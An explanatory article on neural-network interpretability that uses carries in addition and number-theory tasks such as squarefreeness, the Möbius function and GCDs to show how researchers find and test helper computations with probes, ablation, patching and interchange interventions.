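# Helper computations in trained neural networks: how interpretability finds the simple steps behind harder answers

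## What is a helper computation?

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through many small arithmetic steps. During training, an algorithm adjusts the settings of these steps, called weights, over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. No programmer writes the method that the trained network uses, so the field of interpretability looks inside the network to find it.

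One thing that researchers may find there is a helper computation. The target is the output that training pushes the network to produce. A helper is a sub-computation that is easier than the target and makes the target cheaper to compute or to guess. Schoolchildren who add 27 and 64 on paper rely on one: they add 7 and 4, note a carried one, and only then work out the tens digit. Nobody asked for the carried one. It is just handy to have. ("Helper" is only a descriptive label; researchers mostly write of intermediate variables, partial results, features or heuristics.)

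A claim about a helper is only that the network computes a certain quantity somewhere and that this quantity helps produce the output. A full solution requires much more, because it must completely explain how the network gets from input to output, including its errors.

### The carried one

Take two numbers of two digits each, with every digit equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and let the target be the tens digit of their sum. Write A and B for the two tens digits, a and b for the two units digits, and C for the carry, which is 1 if a + b is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. Then the target is

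$$T = (A + B + C) \bmod 10.$$

Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry. Someone who sees only A and B therefore does best to guess that there is no carry, and will be right 55% of the time. If they also know the carry, they will always be right. This makes the carry an exact intermediate, meaning a step in a procedure that gives the right answer.

A simpler method ignores b and predicts a carry whenever a is 5 or more. There is a carry in 35 of the 50 cases where a is that large and in only 10 of the other 50, so this method gets the tens digit right 75% of the time. It gets 16 + 21 wrong, giving a tens digit of 4 instead of 3. Whether a is 5 or more is a proxy, meaning that it correlates with the answer and improves the guesses but isn't enough to solve the problem.

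Proxies can be very accurate, which is partly why they are hard to detect from a model's outputs alone. Suppose the target were whether the sum reaches 100. Checking only whether the tens digits, A and B, add up to at least 10 gives the right answer in 95.5% of cases. The check fails only when the tens digits add up to exactly 9 and the units produce a carry.

### Ease, informativeness and use

A helper can be described by its ease (how little computation it takes), its informativeness (how far it narrows down the target) and its use (whether the network's output depends on it). It can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the target itself is maximally informative, but it doesn't help because computing it is the whole task. Checking whether a is odd is trivial, but the result barely narrows down the target.

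The standard measure of informativeness is mutual information. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity, which comes out in bits if the logarithm is to base 2:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y), \qquad I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The carry is split almost as evenly (45 to 55), so its entropy is 0.99 bits. The tens digit of the sum has ten equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Knowing A and B removes 2.33 of those bits, and knowing the carry as well removes the remaining 0.99.

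| What the guesser has besides A and B | Right guesses | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 55% | 0.99 |
| whether a is odd | 55% | 0.99 |
| whether a is 5 or more | 75% | 0.80 |
| a itself | 75% | 0.71 |
| the carry | 100% | 0 |

The carry C provides 0.99 bits of information about the answer's tens digit T only when the input tens digits A and B are known. Without A and B, all ten values of T are equally likely whether or not there is a carry, so the mutual information between C and T is exactly zero. The relevant measure is therefore the conditional mutual information, I(C; T | A, B), because how useful a helper is depends on what else the network has already computed.

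How easy a helper computation is also depends on the problem it is part of. In a two-digit sum, the carry into the tens column depends only on the units digits. In longer sums, a carry can depend on every pair of digits to its right. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) gives the example 555 + 448 = 1003, where the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through every column. The difficulty comes from pairs that add up to 9, which make up ten of the hundred possible pairs. A pair like 6 and 7 always produces a carry, while 5 and 4 produce one only if they receive a carry from the column to their right. An earlier analysis of five-digit sums, *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), accordingly lists "does this pair make a carry?" and "does this pair make a 9?" as separate sub-tasks, and rates passing carries through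 9s as the most complex sub-task.

### How a helper can add anything at all

It is slightly odd to describe the carry as informative. All four digits are already in the input. Together they fix the tens digit of the sum, so they hold the full 3.32 bits, and the carry is just a function of them. Information theory even has a theorem about this, the data processing inequality. For any function t,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

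Calculating on data can't increase what the data tells about anything else. By this standard every helper is worthless.

The difficulty arises because mutual information measures uncertainty for a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. To a reader who can break any cipher, the encrypted text carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, but to anyone else it carries practically none until it is decrypted.

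Their remedy is to fix a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, and to measure uncertainty by the best that any predictor in V can manage:

$$H_V(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_V(X\to Y) = H_V(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_V(Y\mid X).$$

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the outcome y given x, and ∅ means no input. The difference on the right is the usable information, or V-information. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, processing the input can increase V-information.

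In the addition example, the mutual information is 3.32 bits whether or not the carry is written on the page. Suppose a reader can consult only three of the numbers on the page. With just the four digits there, the best choice is A, B and one of the units digits, which leaves 0.71 bits of uncertainty, so the usable information is 2.61 bits. If the carry, C, is added as a fifth number, the reader can choose A, B and C, and the usable information rises to the full 3.32 bits.

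Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that a computed feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, so the inequality still holds. That seems right, since the inequality is about Shannon mutual information rather than V-information.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes up the same puzzle with bigger examples. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman play from only the rules and a learning procedure. Both are short to write down, so classical information theory implies that it learned next to nothing. Another example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. A reader with unlimited computing power can just run the rules, but a limited reader does better to learn the recurring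 objects that move across the grid and how they interact. These objects appear nowhere in the rules, and they are helpers in the sense used here.

The hard part of applying this to a network is choosing V. Ideally, V would match what the rest of the network, from the point where the helper appears up to the output, can extract, but nobody has a concise description of that. Researchers usually substitute something simple, such as a linear predictor trained on the network's internal numbers (a probe).

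### Where a helper can sit

Most networks compute in layers. Each layer takes numbers from earlier layers, combines them according to its weights, and passes on the result. A network's activations are the numbers it holds at one point in its computation on one input. Researchers look for a helper's value, such as the carry in addition, in the activations because it can change with each input, while the weights stay the same.

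Language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ updates it in two steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

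The first step, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions it has access to and adds in a weighted mixture of their contents. The second step, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each position separately. Both steps add to the stream, so a carry bit that layer 5 puts there remains available to layer 20 unless something cancels it in between. Layer 4 can't use that bit because it runs before layer 5. A helper therefore has to be ready before the step that needs it, and the whole computation has to fit into the transformer's fixed number of layers.

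The value may also be spread across many numbers. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers often find a concept along a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted combination of many numbers, and that an individual number may respond to several unrelated things.

A recurrent network takes its input one piece at a time and passes a state, a fixed-size vector, from each step to the next. *PLOT* (2026) uses a small one with a state of 16 numbers, trained to add two four-bit binary numbers. At each step the network receives one bit from each number, lowest bits first, and produces one bit of the sum. It gets all 256 possible sums right, so its state must contain information about the carry. When the network reaches the second pair of bits, it no longer receives the first pair, but the correct output depends on whether that pair produced a carry. The state must therefore differ between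 the two cases. This argument doesn't apply to a transformer that receives both numbers in full at once, which might use a carry or some other method.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular computation. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a clear example in small two-layer transformers trained on addition. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second layer, attention determines which columns need a carried 1, and the MLP then adds it.

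### Easy, informative and perhaps not used

Evidence from a larger language model suggests that not every network that adds well computes a carry. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the carry among the variables that contestants have to locate. The test runs the model on 17 + 25, which has a carry, and on 30 + 47, which has none. It then copies the supposed carry from the second run into the first, leaving everything else unchanged. If that part of the activations is the carry, and the model uses it, the answer should drop from 42 to 32.

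The methods did poorly. On Gemma-2, a small model from Google, the results were at chance. On Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the best method produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases, which Mueller and colleagues count as only a faint sign of success. In a community competition later that year, the best result for the carry in Llama-3.1 was still 65%, according to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. *Parasite Features* (2026), however, puts the model's accuracy on such two-digit sums at over 99%.

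This result has at least two possible explanations, and it is not yet clear which is right. Mueller and colleagues allow that these models may have no carry variable. Llama-3.1 receives "27" as a single token, so it never gets the 7 by itself, and working column by column is not the obvious method for it. Mueller and colleagues also allow that the carry may be present in a form that a search for directions misses. More flexible searches might find it, but Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible ones can also appear to find variables that the model doesn't have. Kruthoff reports suggestive evidence for the carrying procedure in three language models of about 7 billion parameters, which is somewhat at odds with the Llama result.

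### Why look for less than the full solution

Large networks contain too much computation for anyone to understand in full, so some simplification is unavoidable. The online essay *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* distinguishes explaining one part exactly, like quoting a chapter of a book, from describing the whole roughly, like summarizing it. A helper can belong to either kind of explanation. Pinning down the carry in a two-layer transformer explains one part exactly. Finding that a chess program represents whether a king is safe is closer to a rough description of the whole, and it can be useful even while it remains unclear how the program uses that fact.

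Researchers can also test a claim about a helper without explaining the rest of the network. For example, they can check a suspected carry in a small transformer without knowing how the network adds the digits in each column or turns the result into an output token. If altering the suspected carry doesn't change the tens digit by one, that is evidence against the claim.

A helper computation can be harder to find than a whole circuit, however. *MIB* also scores methods for finding circuits, by how closely the circuits reproduce the full model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. A perfect score is 0. On Llama-3.1's arithmetic, random circuits score 0.75, and the best methods of Mueller and colleagues scored 0.00 after rounding. So for the same model and kind of problem, researchers could identify very accurately which parts mattered and still not find the carry among them.

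Sometimes the helper is the part of the model that someone cares about. Barez and colleagues list deception that doesn't show in the outputs among the cases where looking inside a model is most necessary. Someone checking for such deception can study one internal quantity and its effect on what the model does without explaining the model's grammar or arithmetic, though they may miss other computations that produce the same behaviour.

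## When does a network use a cheap proxy instead of solving the task?

Training pushes a network towards accurate outputs, and a proxy can provide much of that accuracy with far less computation than the target needs. A proxy's accuracy depends on the target and on how the problem is presented to the network. Some of the clearest cases come from number theory, where researchers can derive a proxy's accuracy mathematically.

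### Squarefree numbers

A whole number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. So 30 is squarefree, but 12 isn't, because 4 divides it. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if n is not squarefree. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so μ(15) = 1 and μ(30) = −1. Its square, μ²(n), is 1 for squarefree numbers and 0 for all others.

Whether n is squarefree and the value of μ(n) are both easy to compute from the prime factors of n, but factoring large numbers is hard, and no known method does much better than factoring. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, trained small transformers on both functions. About 60.79% of whole numbers are squarefree (exactly 6/π²), so always answering "squarefree" is right about 60.79% of the time. The most common value of μ(n) is 0, and always answering 0 is right 39.2% of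 the time.

A network that receives n in the ordinary way can easily beat this. Most numbers with a square divisor have a small one, so checking divisibility by 4, 9 and 25 already predicts squarefreeness with about 97% accuracy. Lowry-Duda, paraphrasing the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, describes the likely result of further training as "nearly 100% accuracy and nearly 0% understanding".

To see whether a network could find anything else, Lowry-Duda chose an encoding that hides the squares. The network receives only the remainders of n after division by each of the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. For 25, these are 1 (dividing by 2), 1 (by 3), 0 (by 5), and so on. The remainders determine n uniquely by the Chinese remainder theorem, since n never exceeds 10¹³ in these experiments. The encoding therefore loses no information, but it makes much of it hard to use. For example, the remainder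 after division by 2 shows whether n is even but not whether it is a multiple of 4, and the only apparent way to find that out is to reconstruct n from the remainders.

The transformers had four layers and about 10 million weights, and trained on 1.8 million numbers. Within two rounds of 100,000 examples, they reached 70.64% accuracy on squarefreeness and 50.98% on the Möbius function, and more training didn't help.

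### The failed explanations

One plausible explanation was that the network partly reconstructs n. If so, similar transformers should manage other tasks that require reconstruction, so Lowry-Duda trained several more:

- Given the remainders modulo the first 10 primes, they failed completely to output n.
- Given all 100 remainders, they did no better than chance at deciding whether n was in the lower half of its range.
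- They did poorly at finding n mod 4 from the 100 remainders. Lowry-Duda found this surprising, since it is closely related to recognizing multiples of 4.
- Without the remainder modulo 3, they couldn't recover it from the others.

In a fifth experiment, Lowry-Duda replaced the first hundred primes with the second hundred, from 547 to 1223, and accuracy on squarefreeness fell to chance. The remainders modulo these primes also determine n uniquely, so the input still contained enough information to determine the answer. A transformer trained on only n mod 2 and n mod 3 reached 70.1% accuracy, almost as good as the network trained on remainders for all of the first hundred primes.

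### Why parity is worth almost ten points

Every even squarefree number is twice an odd squarefree number. The even ones up to some limit therefore correspond to the odd ones up to half that limit, so there are about half as many of them. That means one third of squarefree numbers are even and two thirds are odd. Since half of all numbers are even,

$$P(\text{squarefree}\mid\text{even}) = \frac{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{6}{\pi^2}}{\tfrac12} \approx 0.405, \qquad P(\text{squarefree}\mid\text{odd}) = \frac{\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac{6}{\pi^2}}{\tfrac12} \approx 0.811.$$

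The best strategy for someone who knows only whether n is even is to answer "not squarefree" for even numbers and "squarefree" for odd ones. This is right with probability

$$\tfrac12(1-0.405) + \tfrac12(0.811) \approx 0.703.$$

The remainder modulo 3 adds information, but it turns out not to change any of the guesses:

| n | Share of all numbers | Chance of being squarefree | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
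| even, multiple of 3 | 1/6 | 30% | not squarefree |
| even, not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 46% | not squarefree |
| odd, multiple of 3 | 1/6 | 61% | squarefree |
| odd, not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 91% | squarefree |

Checking more primes barely helps either. Half of all even numbers are multiples of 4, whatever their remainders modulo odd primes, so "squarefree" is never the better guess for an even number. Other primes can change the guess only for a few odd numbers with several small prime factors, such as odd multiples of 105. Lowry-Duda calculates that knowing which of the first 25 primes divide n allows an accuracy of 70.34%. The trained network reaches 70.64%, but the published counts cover 20,000 test numbers, so sampling error would produce a gap of about this size.

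Parity is a proxy here rather than an exact intermediate, since knowing that n is odd leaves nearly all the work of factoring it. Lowry-Duda says that discussing the results with other mathematicians was often misleading because they thought of ways to *compute* μ(n), while the network had only learned to *predict* it. Unlike a method for computing μ(n), a predictor only has to be right often, not for every n.

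### The sign that the networks never learned

Parity also accounts for most of the accuracy on the Möbius function. Answering 0 for even numbers is right 59.5% of the time, and answering 1 for odd numbers is right 40.5% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 50%. Also using n mod 3 would raise this to 51.5%, because an odd multiple of 3 is more likely to have μ(n) = 0 than either of the other two values. The network's accuracy of 50.98% is no higher than this, so it isn't evidence that the network could tell 1 from −1.

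The breakdown of its answers supports the same conclusion. The network recognized 6,688 of the 7,852 test numbers with μ(n) = 0, but only 2,305 of the 6,092 with μ(n) = 1 and 1,203 of the 6,056 with μ(n) = −1. The balance between the last two shifted during training with no consistent pattern. Lowry-Duda then removed all numbers that aren't squarefree from the training and test data. Accuracy was still about 50%, which is chance level when only two answers are possible.

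Hiding the squares is probably not what made the sign hard. Lowry-Duda (2026) reports in the slides of a talk, *Using ML to guide and inspire rigorous computational number theory*, that networks trained on n itself slowly approach 70% accuracy on the Möbius function. A network that detected squarefree numbers perfectly but guessed their sign at random would score about the same, 69.6%.

Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, proves that one kind of training fails on this problem. The theorem covers fully connected networks, where every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next, of any depth and width. The network receives the remainders of n modulo d primes, with each remainder as a point on a circle (remainder r modulo p is at the angle 2πr/p). Its weights start at random. Each training step then moves them in the direction that reduces the mean squared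 error, with a cap on the size of the gradient and some added random noise. The number of steps, the cap and the inverse of the noise level may grow no faster than a fixed power of d. For any positive c and A, once d is large enough, the trained network f satisfies

$$P\big[\,\lVert \mu - f\rVert^2 \le \lVert\mu\rVert^2 - d^{-c}\,\big] < d^{-A}.$$

Here ‖μ − f‖² is the network's mean squared error, and ‖μ‖² is the error of a network that outputs 0 for every n. So the trained network almost certainly does no better than a constant, except perhaps by a tiny amount. Detecting squarefree numbers wouldn't help, because if 1 and −1 are equally likely for them, the output with the lowest expected squared error is still 0.

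The proof starts from a symmetry. Rotating the circles doesn't change how well this kind of training works, so if it could learn μ, it could also learn every rotated version of μ. Pozdnyakov combines this with a theorem that Davenport proved in 1937, which implies that μ has almost no correlation with any regular wave:

$$\sup_\theta\Big|\sum_{n<X}\mu(n)\,e^{2\pi i n\theta}\Big| \ll_A \frac{X}{(\log X)^A}\quad\text{for every } A>0.$$

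So any fixed function correlates very little, on average, with the rotated versions of μ. The gradient therefore contains so little information about which version is the target that noise obscures it.

The theorem doesn't cover Lowry-Duda's transformers, although it would lead one to expect their failure. Pozdnyakov lists three ways around it: a different encoding, a method that can detect the rotations, or a different kind of training method. A transformer that learns its own representation of the digits and trains by ordinary stochastic gradient descent falls outside all the theorem's assumptions, but Pozdnyakov conjectures that it would still fail. Lowry-Duda is more hopeful, and has challenged others to train a model that distinguishes μ(n) = 1 from μ(n) = −1 more than 51% of the time, using only inputs that are quick to compute from n.

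A second theoretical result has limited relevance to how hard μ is to learn. Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026), in *Arithmetic functions and learning theory*, show that for numbers up to R, any method guaranteed to learn every function in a certain class containing μ needs a number of examples proportional to R. This class is so large that, on a fixed share of the numbers up to R, it includes every possible pattern of signs, so the bound would hold however easy μ itself was to learn. Burstein and colleagues are clear that the result doesn't concern μ in isolation.

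### Divisibility rules and the number base

Lowry-Duda's experiments build on Charton (2023), *Learning the greatest common divisor*, which shows how the way a problem is written can make some helpers much easier to compute than others. Charton trained four-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers up to a million, written as digits in some base. The networks were right on 84.7% of random pairs in base 10 and 94.7% in base 30, but only 61.3% in base 31.

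Despite these respectable figures, the base-10 network got only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100 right, and the base-31 network got two. About 61% (6/π²) of random pairs have a GCD of 1, so a network can score well by answering 1 whenever it detects no larger common divisor.

Charton could predict nearly all the answers, including the wrong ones, from a short list of divisors. In base 10, the list contains 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 5, 25 and their products. The network outputs the largest number on the list that divides both inputs, so it answers 5 for pairs whose GCD is 15, and 1 for pairs whose GCD is 7. In base 2, where the list contains only powers of two, it answers 1 in both cases. The divisors on each list are those that can be checked from a number's last digits. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and the last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4 or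 25. In base 31, the last digit shows only whether it is divisible by 31.

These divisibility checks are exact intermediate steps, unlike parity in the squarefree problem. A network that could check every prime power could work out the GCD, but Charton's networks learn only some of the checks. Some learn more with long training. A base-1000 network made no visible progress for about 100 epochs (rounds of 300,000 examples), then went from 0.2% to 93% accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 within five epochs. Charton describes the method as a sieve, in which each newly learned prime splits the existing groups of pairs. This differs from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding GCDs.

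Charton also made every GCD from 1 to 100 equally common in training. In base 10, accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in a single epoch. However, the network still used its helper, grouping the pairs in much the same way, which would have been easy to miss from the accuracy alone. Pairs with a GCD of 1, 3, 7, 9 or 11 still mostly received the same answer, but that answer was usually 1 in one epoch, 73 two epochs later and 7 the epoch after that. No GCD was now more common than the others, so training no longer favored one answer for the group.

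### Getting part of the problem exactly right

A network can have low accuracy without relying on a proxy. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) uses a problem based on the Collatz sequence. Given an odd number n, the network must output the result of repeatedly replacing n with (3n + 1)/2 until it is even, then halving it until it is odd again. Starting from 7, the steps give 11, 17, 26 and finally 13, which is the correct output. The hard part is knowing how many times to repeat each step, which depends on the last binary digits of n.

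Charton and Narayanan's base-11 network was right only 37% of the time. But it was at least 96% accurate on numbers that leave a remainder of 1, 9 or 11 when divided by 16, and less than 1% accurate on the rest. Networks in other bases learned the same kinds of groups in the same order, and each group corresponds to particular numbers of repetitions. In over 90% of errors, the output matched the result of correct arithmetic with the wrong number of repetitions. Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks don't rely on shortcuts.

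One possible reason is that guessing helps so little here. The first 50 million odd numbers produce 23.5 million different answers, so a proxy that narrowed the answers down to a few thousand would still almost never produce the right one. Squarefreeness has only two possible answers, so even a weak correlation with the right one improves the score.

### What restricted inputs can show

Lowry-Duda found the role of parity by removing inputs and training new networks, without examining any weights. Language researchers call this a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how researchers cut every training and test example down to a chosen part of the input, then train a new model from scratch and test it. If the new model does well, that part of the input contains usable information about the target. But the test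 doesn't involve the original model, which might be doing something else.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a language model uses the whole input when it decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. A model trained on only one of the two sentences got 70% right, against 91% for a model that had both, so the full model could have been ignoring the premise much of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger then rewrote premises so that the right answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. The full model was right in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, and in 42% for the sixth, where an open hypothesis became an implied one. It was therefore mostly using the premise, but *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial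 Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that models with the full input may still rely on only part of it, depending on the task and the data.

The evidence about squarefree numbers is stronger, because the restricted network was almost as accurate as the full one. Lowry-Duda also reports that scrambling the trained network's inputs, without retraining it, had practically no effect on accuracy as long as the remainders modulo 2, 3 and 5 stayed in place.

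Even so, the network's output isn't simply parity. About 10,000 of the 20,000 test numbers must have been even, but the published counts show that the network labelled only 7,345 numbers as not squarefree, so it labelled at least 2,500 or so even numbers as squarefree. This can reduce accuracy very little, since even numbers that aren't divisible by 3, 5 or 7 are squarefree 48% of the time. Two networks can therefore combine the same few remainders differently and be equally accurate.

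A restricted network's failure is harder to interpret. Lowry-Duda calls a small transformer a "one-sided oracle" because its success shows that the inputs contain information about the target, but its failure might only mean that the model or the training data was too small. For example, the second hundred primes determine n completely, yet the network did no better than chance. A simple pattern can also be visible only in the whole input. Feng and colleagues built a dataset with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that only the two words together revealed the answer. A model could get every answer right with both sentences but could only guess with one.

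Charton also inferred the rules for GCDs from the networks' inputs and outputs, and these rules predict the networks' answers almost perfectly. But a base-2 network would give the same answers whether it counted the zeros at the end of each number or compared the endings with a memorized list. Finding out which method it uses requires examining and changing its activations.

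## How is a suspected helper tested?

When researchers can name a helper in advance, they can calculate its correct value for every input and then look for that value inside the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper about whether explanations of networks are unique, calls this strategy "what-then-where". A probe, the weakest test, only reads the activations. Stronger tests change the activations and compare the new output with the predicted one.

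Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the stronger tests with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the target is whether the two pairs agree in being equal or unequal:

$$T = \big[(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big].$$

The target is true for A, A, B, B (both pairs equal) and for A, B, C, D (both unequal), but false for A, B, C, C (only one equal). The obvious helpers are whether the first pair is equal and whether the second pair is equal. Like the carry, each is an exact intermediate that is useless by itself. If half of all pairs are equal, knowing whether the first pair is equal still leaves a 50% chance that the target is true. A network could also compute the target without these helpers, for example by keeping the identities of the objects until the last step.

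### Reading the value with a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs, record its activations at one layer, and label each recording with the helper's correct value. They then fit a small predictor to these examples, leaving the network itself unchanged, and score the predictor on inputs that they held back. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear version as

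$$y \sim \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where h is the vector of activations, A and b contain the probe's own weights, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the possible values. For a yes-or-no helper, this amounts to a single direction w and a threshold. The probe answers "yes" if w · h + b is above zero.

High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that the network computes the helper, because the probe may be computing it instead. Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that still determine the input.

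One control is to train the same probe on the raw inputs. In two-digit addition, for example, a linear probe can read the carry perfectly from the two units digits by adding them. A linear probe that does equally well on a later layer might therefore show only that the layer still contains the digits.

"Is the first pair equal?" is a better candidate for a linear probe. Suppose the objects are random vectors, spread symmetrically around zero, and half of the pairs are equal. Any weighted sum of the inputs is then also symmetric around zero within each group, equal and unequal, so a threshold can cut off at most half of either group. The best linear probe on the input puts half of the unequal pairs on one side and everything else on the other, so it is right 75% of the time. If a linear probe on a hidden layer (one between input and output) does much better, that layer contains the comparison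 in a more usable form than the input does.

A probe may be able to read a suspected helper's value from a network even if training didn't put it there, since even a layer with random weights mixes its inputs in non-linear ways. Researchers therefore also train the probe on an untrained copy of the network. Training can explain only the difference in the probe's accuracy between the two copies. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier evidence that giving the probe fewer examples helps reveal this difference.

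They introduced the control task, which measures how much a probe can memorize. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, one of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Computing these tags wouldn't help a language model predict text, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

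| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe is a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task, but it can memorize nearly everything. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

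That explanation hints at a weakness of control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a different kind of probe, which gets 74% of random tags right. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the activations contain, so the control score partly reflects how accessible that identity is.

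Researchers have adapted the idea to other kinds of helper. For numerical values, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the correct values among the inputs, retrains the probe ten times, and reports

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real values}}{\text{average error on the shuffled values}}.$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than on shuffled values scores 0.

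A control has to rule out the particular shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama-3.1 and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

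These probes depend on the researcher choosing the right layer and, in a transformer, the right token position. The probe must also be able to read the network's encoding. For example, a linear probe can miss a value that the network encodes non-linearly. No probe, however selective, can show that the network uses a value it finds.

### Removing, copying and pushing

To test use, researchers have to intervene. The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces the activations of some part of the network with reference values, such as zeros or averages. Barez and colleagues measure the damage with a necessity score:

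$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance after ablation}}{\text{normal performance}}.$$

They recommend comparing the result with the effect of ablating random parts of the same size, since removing almost anything may do some harm.

A high necessity score can be misleading about a specific helper, and the pattern of errors is more informative. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers perfectly, and a researcher sets the part suspected of holding the carry to "no carry" on every input. If that part holds only the carry, the tens digit should still be right in 55% of sums, and every error should occur on a sum with a carry and be one too low (or 9 instead of 0). The necessity score is then only 0.45. If the ablation instead reduces the tens digit to random guessing, the score is 0.90, but this is worse evidence for a carry because it suggests that the part also holds something else.

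An intervention on the carry should also leave the units digit intact. Barez and colleagues define specificity as an intervention's effect on the behaviour of interest, divided by its total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. Their sufficiency score is the share of normal performance that remains when researchers ablate everything except the part in question. This score suits whole circuits better than single helpers. Even a genuine carry would score about 0.1, because without the tens digits all ten answers are equally likely.

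If ablation has no effect, the network probably doesn't depend on that part for the task, though it may hold a second copy of the value elsewhere. This test requires the researcher to know where the helper is, but not how the network encodes it.

Patching replaces a part's activations with those from a run on another input, so the new values are at least ones the network produces there. If the output changes towards the other run's output, the part holds information that differs between the two inputs and affects the output. Which information this is depends on the inputs chosen. For example, 17 + 25 has a carry and 17 + 22 doesn't. If patching from the second run into the first changes the answer's tens digit from 4 to 3, the patched part might hold the carry, but it might instead hold the last digit of the second number, 5 or 2, from which later layers work out the carry.

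Steering pushes the activations along a chosen direction, which can come from a probe:

$$h' = h + \alpha w.$$

Suppose w is the direction of a successful probe for "is the first pair equal?". A researcher can choose α so that the probe's reading changes from "no" to "yes". If the network relies on the same direction, its output should change from true to false when the second pair is unequal, and from false to true when it is equal. Seeing both changes would be good evidence that the network uses this direction, because a general push towards "true" would not explain the changes from true to false.

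A failure is harder to interpret, because the probe's direction is the one that best predicts the helper, and later layers may depend on a different one. A large enough α will change the output even then, because it pushes the activations far outside their normal range. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend trying several strengths, checking for side effects on other behaviours, and using random directions as a baseline.

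### Swapping one value between two runs

Interchange interventions turn patching into a test of a specific hypothesis. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm for the task, with the suspected helper as one of its variables, and assigns some part V of the network to that helper. The network then processes two inputs, the base and the source. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a compact definition, which in slightly simpler notation is

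$$\text{output} = M_{V \leftarrow V(\text{source})}(\text{base}).$$

The network M runs on the base input, except that V takes the value it had in the source run. Everything after V then runs as usual. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the predicted output.

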